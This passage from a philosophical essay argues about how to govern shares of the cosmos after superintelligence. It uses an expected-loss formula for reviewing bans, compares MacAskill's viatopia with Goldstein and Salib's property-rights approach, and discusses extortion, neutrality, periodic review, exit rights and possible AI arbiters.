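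The delegates could deal with this by first giving every holder a share whose conditions met a standard of neutrality, and only then letting holders trade away freedoms for things they wanted more. A group could refuse a trade and still have a share it could use, so accepting one would be a real choice.

### How strict review should be when the judge may be wrong

Even an honest judge will sometimes strike down a ban that was needed or uphold one that was not. How strictly judges should review bans depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the banned conduct does no harm that would justify the ban, *W* the loss from a wrongful ban, and *H* the loss from wrongly allowing the conduct. Upholding the ban has an expected loss of *pW*, and striking it down has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H*. Striking it down is better when

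*pW* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H*/(*W* + *H*).

If *H* is three times *W*, the threshold is 3/4, so the judge should leave the ban alone unless the chance that the conduct is harmless exceeds 75 percent.

| Size of *H* | Strike the ban down if *p* exceeds | Closest American standard |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth of *W* | 0.10 | Strict scrutiny |
| Equal to *W* | 0.50 | Something in between |
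| Three times *W* | 0.75 | Fairly lenient review |
| Ninety-nine times *W* | 0.99 | Rational-basis review |

Judge Richard Posner proposed the same comparison in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986). A maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, which wanted a court order to keep the contract in force until the trial. Under Posner's formula, a judge grants such an order only if the harm to the plaintiff from refusing it, multiplied by the plaintiff's chance of winning, exceeds the harm to the defendant from granting it, multiplied by the chance that the plaintiff will lose. He added harm to third parties to whichever side it belonged on. He wrote that he was not offering a new legal standard, and he acknowledged that judges usually cannot put numbers on these harms and chances.

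The formula also makes the tests from the Hialeah case useful even when nobody cares about lawmakers' motives for their own sake. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5, and the judge then finds that the ban exempts almost everyone else who does similar damage. If lawmakers are four times as likely to write such a ban when the harm is not serious as when it is, *p* rises to 0.8, which is enough to strike down a ban with a threshold of 0.75.

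A judge who relied on the formula alone would miss several things, including whether a loss can be undone. Suppose *W* and *H* are both 100 for a permanent ban, so the threshold is 0.5, and a judge who puts *p* at 0.6 should strike it down. Now suppose the ban will last only until a review. If it is wrongful, the shrine-builders start late and lose 2 units. If the judge wrongly lifts it, minds suffer 10 units in the meantime, which nobody can undo. The threshold is now 10/12, or about 0.83, so the same judge should keep the ban for the time being. The loss from waiting can be larger, though. Goldstein and Salib point out that every year of delay puts more of the cosmos out of reach.

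People will also disagree about how to measure *W* and *H*. If everyone agrees that *H* is 3 units, but the majority puts the loss of a shrine at 1 unit and the shrine-builders put it at 99, the majority's threshold is 0.75 and the shrine-builders' is about 0.03. The two groups will want opposite rulings at almost any plausible value of *p*. The judge could measure each group's loss as a fraction of everything it hoped to achieve, but groups would then have a reason to claim they cared about nothing except the thing under threat.

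The estimate of *p* is unreliable when the judge finds a creed repellent, and this bias would affect the same few groups in every case. The formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them. This is a good reason to make whoever wants a ban prove the harm, even where the numbers seem to favour leniency.

### Viatopia and ordinary liberal institutions

MacAskill would judge a settlement partly by what it lets people discover later. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he calls his goal viatopia, a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares humanity to lost travellers who do not know where they should go but can see that higher ground would help. He rejects utopian blueprints because of their terrible record, and he thinks solving problems one at a time gives too little guidance when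 superintelligent AI could bring many huge problems at once.

His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, gains from trade and keeping a wide range of futures possible. The last of these is a reason not to ban harmless projects permanently, since one of them might turn out to be the best thing anyone could do. But the list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement, so he too would have to make some terms very hard to change.

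Goldstein and Salib suspect that viatopia sounds liberal in the abstract but could turn illiberal in practice. They focus on MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50 percent of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine two strategies. In one, a small, well-meaning group seizes power, with a 20 percent chance of producing a society worth 50 percent of the maximum. The other keeps markets and democracy and is certain to produce a society worth 45 percent. The coup's expected value is only 10 percent of the maximum, but it is the only strategy that could reach the threshold. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which strategy a viatopian would choose.

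This is a fair objection to treating the threshold as a target, but MacAskill gives the threshold only in a note, to make the term "near-best" precise. He also has reasons to reject the coup. He favours spreading power widely because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, and his definition lets people deny that a future reached through a dictator's seizure of power is near-best. The disagreement is more about how much anyone should design in advance than about goals.

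Goldstein and Salib would design very little. They think that clear property rights in medium-sized pieces, even if they go to whoever arrives first, would work better than collective ownership or equal division, because trade moves resources to the people who value them most. They note that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel began with enormous advantages, yet neither dominates world markets today. This approach would appeal to the shrine-builders, who could buy matter and build on it without asking any delegate to approve of their aims.

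Goldstein and Salib's examples are weaker than they look, because a government with power over Standard Oil broke it up. An owner who wants to use a galaxy forever also has less reason to sell it than an owner who wants money. And the majority in a democracy could still pass the cap on uninhabited structures as an ordinary law. Goldstein and Salib rely on entrenched rights to prevent such laws, so they need some version of free-exercise law as much as MacAskill does.

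### Rules against threats

Some holders might create suffering, or threaten to, because others would pay them not to. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion was his "biggest worry" about a world of widely shared power and trade. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave the example of paying people to close factory farms. Somebody could then plan the worst farm imaginable to be paid not to open it, and the payers could not tell that person from a real farmer.

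In their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable. They say little about why, but the doubt might be right. A group that is good at making threats would lose something valuable if threats became illegal, and it may demand compensation, which would also be extortion. An enforcer strong enough to stop every holder from carrying out threats would also be strong enough to make threats of its own. The groups with the best values may be the least willing to threaten anyone, so they could lose most of their resources to threats even if none were ever carried out.

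To separate believers from opportunists, American judges may ask whether a religious belief is sincere, but not whether it is true. MacAskill's concerns include people who alter their own minds to strengthen their bargaining position. They would pass this test because they would sincerely believe that the universe needed more suffering. A ban on all severe suffering, whatever the motive, avoids the problem because it leaves extortionists with nothing lawful to threaten, and nobody has to judge their sincerity.

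### Whether neutrality takes sides

A theocrat might reject the whole project as a way for liberalism to govern other value systems. The theocrat would argue that if one religion is true, it is absurd to divide the future equally between its followers and everyone else, and that only liberals believe judges should be forbidden to consider whether a religion is true. A total utilitarian could object in the same way to giving galaxies to people who will leave them empty.

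Much of this is correct. Rawls accepted that no set of institutions helps every way of life equally. A settlement that lets members leave will suit creeds that value choice. David Enoch, a philosopher of law at Oxford, thinks liberals have been defending their position in the wrong way. In a 2025 interview with Yascha Mounk, he discussed how to fight for liberalism as a set of values. Someone who followed his advice would admit that neutrality is partisan and defend it as right.

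That reply is honest, but it will not persuade the theocrat. A better one appeals to the theocrat's own aims. Under neutral terms, theocrats get a share and can run it as their god commands, as long as they do not injure outsiders or people who cannot leave. If another group's ideal governed everything, they might get nothing. Suppose three groups each have an equal chance of winning a war for 100 galaxies, and the war would destroy 20 of them. Each group can expect about 27 galaxies from fighting and 33 from an equal division. Even a group that values every extra galaxy as much as the last should prefer the equal division.

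The argument fails for a group that is sure to win. If the theocrats were certain to win, they would get all 80 surviving galaxies, so only a moral argument could persuade them to accept a third of the original 100. Neutrality is therefore easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will be strongest, which is another reason to settle the rules early.

### Periodic review, exit and outside judges

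Periodic review would make mistaken bans less harmful, and it can make people more willing to sign. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* (2025) gives the precedent of Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites that began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

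Stronger parties could use each review to take more. The delegates could reduce this risk by letting reviewers reconsider conduct conditions but not the shares themselves. They would also have to decide what happens if a review ends in deadlock. A cap on shrines should probably lapse and a ban on torture should continue, because the worse mistakes would be keeping the cap and losing the ban. In distant galaxies, where no reviewer's decision would arrive in time, the original terms would have to include any expiry date.

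Posner's case suggests a further safeguard. The distributor had to post a $5 million bond, from which the manufacturer could recover its losses if the order turned out to be a mistake. Holders who wanted to ban a rival's project could likewise set aside star systems to compensate the rival if a later review found no serious harm. This would make them think harder before proposing a ban out of dislike. A bond from the rival would not be an adequate safeguard for letting a project that might involve torture go ahead, because no later compensation could make up for the torture.

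Protected exit, which Alexander's archipelago guarantees, helps people trapped inside a share much more than it helps the group that holds it. A shrine-builder can't escape a cap by leaving if it binds every holder. Exit also does little for people who must leave with nothing. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), members of a Hutterite farming colony in Manitoba had been expelled after joining another church. The Supreme Court of Canada held that they had no right to any of the colony's property, because its members had agreed to own everything in common. Letting people take part of the share with them would make the right to leave usable, although a hostile group could then send in false converts to join and leave with resources. Requiring a long period of membership before anyone could claim a portion would make that slower and harder.

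An outside judge would be the most direct replacement for a court, but a settlement that included everyone would have no outsiders. In commercial arbitration, each side usually chooses one judge, and those two choose a third. This could work for a dispute between two holders, but it would work less well for a dispute between one group and all the rest. Enforcement would also be a problem. When Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting rebels, the United States withdrew from the case in 1985 and did not comply when the court ruled against it in 1986.

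In an interview with Forethought, Goldstein and Salib also discussed using language models as impartial arbiters. A machine with no share would have nothing to gain from a forfeiture, but the parties would have to agree on how to train it, and a group that controlled the training could decide every later case in advance. Goldstein and Salib are wary of letting an artificial superintelligence impose its moral conclusions on society, and would prefer it to argue for them in public like anybody else. This is also a reason to give an artificial judge factual questions, such as how much matter a shrine uses or whether a telescope uses as much. Holders might agree on how to measure that even if they never agree about the value of shrines.
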